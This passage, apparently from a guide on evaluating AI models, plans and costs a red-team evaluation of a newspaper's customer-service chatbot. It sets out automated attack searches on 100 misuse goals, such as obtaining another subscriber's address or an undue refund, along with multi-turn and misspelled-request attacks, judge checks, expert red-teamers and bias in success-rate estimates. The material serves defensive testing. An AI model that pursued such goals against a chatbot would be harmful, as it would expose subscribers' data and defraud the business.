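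For the automated attack, the newspaper writes 100 goals, such as obtaining another subscriber's address or a refund that isn't due. At 800 attempts per goal, the limit that Nasr and colleagues used, this takes up to 80,000 queries to the chatbot. Each attempt also needs one call to write it and another for a judge to rate the answer, so the total is up to 240,000 calls, all assumed to have the same price. People also label 400 of the chatbot's answers to attacks to check the judge's ratings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's good record on ordinary answers may not carry over to answers produced under attack, so the newspaper can't rely on a check done on other data. Finally, experts spend 200 hours trying to break the chatbot by hand.

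The first column of figures shows this budget. The other two show how the newspaper might spend about the same amount if it were mainly worried about unequal service or misuse.

| Item | Balanced | Mainly unequal service | Mainly misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for group test | 6,400 ($12,800) | 14,400 ($28,800) | 1,600 ($3,200) |
| Labels for shift test | 400 ($800) | 400 ($800) | 400 ($800) |
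| Labels to check the judge | 400 ($800) | 400 ($800) | 1,000 ($2,000) |
| Queries for perturbation, group and shift tests | 30,800 ($185) | 38,800 ($233) | 26,000 ($156) |
| Calls for automated attack | 240,000 ($1,440) | 240,000 ($1,440) | 720,000 ($4,320) |
| Expert hours | 200 ($30,000) | 90 ($13,500) | 235 ($35,250) |
| Total | $46,000 | $45,600 | $45,700 |

Labels and experts account for more than 96% of the cost of the balanced budget, and would still account for about 93% if they cost half as much. The newspaper would save very little by running fewer perturbations or a shorter attack, so it should probably run both in full whatever else it does.

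A more expensive model doesn't change this much. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 and $40 per million tokens. Using either for every call would raise the cost of the calls from about $1,600 to $6,500, or 13% of the new total. Discounts matter even less. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it can process later in bulk, which suits tests with a fixed list of queries, but those cost less than $200 here. The discount is less suited to adaptive searches, which need the answers to one round of queries before they can write the next.

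Long conversations could make the calls much more expensive, though. The red team in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) expanded 808 seed prompts into about 15,000 attack prompts, and its most advanced attacks were conversations of up to 20 turns. If each of the newspaper's 80,000 attempts were a 20-turn conversation, the calls would cost at least $28,800, nearly as much as the experts. The actual cost would be higher because each new turn usually resends the earlier ones.

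### If the main concern is unequal service

With 14,400 labels, the newspaper could label 900 messages per group, which would reduce the gap that appears by chance to about 2.4 points. It would learn more by using the same number of labels in two stages. It first labels 400 messages per group, as before, and then labels 2,000 new ones from each of the four groups with the lowest scores. If those four groups are equally well served, the lowest of their new scores will be only about 0.9 points too low on average.

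The worst-served group may not be among the four chosen in the first stage. If the chatbot is right 74% of the time for that group and 80% for the other 15, the first stage will miss the group about one time in 40. If the chatbot is right 77% of the time for that group, the first stage will miss it about one time in four. So the two-stage plan works well for measuring large inequalities accurately, but a newspaper that cares about differences of 3 points should take more than four groups into the second stage.

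The extra labels use up more than half of the money for experts. The automated attack is cheap enough for the newspaper to keep, and it would still find the easiest ways to abuse the chatbot.

### If the main concern is misuse

Here the newspaper cuts the group test to 100 messages per group, which can reveal only large failures. These 1,600 messages and the 400 from the shift test still provide the 2,000 items needed for the perturbation test. The savings pay for three separate searches per goal, more checks on the judge, and another 35 expert hours.

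Giving every goal the same number of attempts is simple but wasteful, since an attacker will achieve some goals quickly and may never achieve others. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a coding agent on ten tasks, they instead let their attacker choose which task to work on next and carry lessons from one task to another. This is probably a better way to find failures, but it makes success rates harder to compare, because the number of attempts on each goal depends on what happened on the others.

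How to split the budget between automated search and experts is a matter of judgement. One expert hour costs $150, as much as 25,000 calls or about 8,300 complete attempts. An automated search is likely to find more for that money than an expert who rewords known tricks. Experts are worth their price when they think of goals or situations that nobody gave to the search, so the newspaper should reserve some of their hours for work beyond the original 100 goals.

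### Why the order matters

Cheap tests can show where to spend money on expensive ones. If swapped letters often make the chatbot choose the wrong action, the attack search can begin with misspelled requests. If the chatbot does worst on messages from native Polish speakers, the newspaper can hire a red-teamer who speaks Polish. The automated search should normally run before the experts start, so that they don't spend hours finding attacks that a program can find for a few dollars.

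This makes the experts' results harder to interpret. Suppose the search reaches 60 of the 100 goals and the experts then reach 10 of the remaining 40. Together they have reached 70% of the goals. The experts' 25% success rate applies only to goals the search had failed to reach, so comparing it with the search's 60% doesn't show that people are weaker attackers than the program.

A more serious problem arises when an evaluator uses the same data to find the worst case and to estimate how bad it is. Suppose the newspaper tries 50 attack templates 40 times each, and all have a true success rate of 10%. Chance alone will make one stand out, as with the lowest of 16 group scores. The highest observed success rate will be about 22% on average, but new runs of that template will succeed 10% of the time on average.

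Chang and colleagues avoided this bias by using half of a model's answers to choose the prompts that worked best on it and the other half to score those prompts. The newspaper needs the same separation. In the two-stage group test, it should use only the 2,000 new messages to estimate a group's accuracy, because it chose the group partly for its low score on the first 400. It should adjust its attack method on a few practice goals and then keep it unchanged for the 100 goals that count. Messages that experts wrote to make the chatbot fail don't belong in the random sample that measures ordinary accuracy.

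Public attack prompts can cause a similar problem when the developer has already trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that screen for harmful content. It reports a generalisation gap of 57.2 percentage points and recommends testing on unpublished prompts.

Keeping the search and the estimate separate costs almost nothing for attacks, since another 400 runs of the winning template would cost $2.40, plus another $2.40 for the judge. It is expensive for groups, because the 8,000 new labels cost $16,000. An evaluator who only wants examples of failures for the developer to fix can search all the data, as long as nobody later quotes the results as a failure rate.
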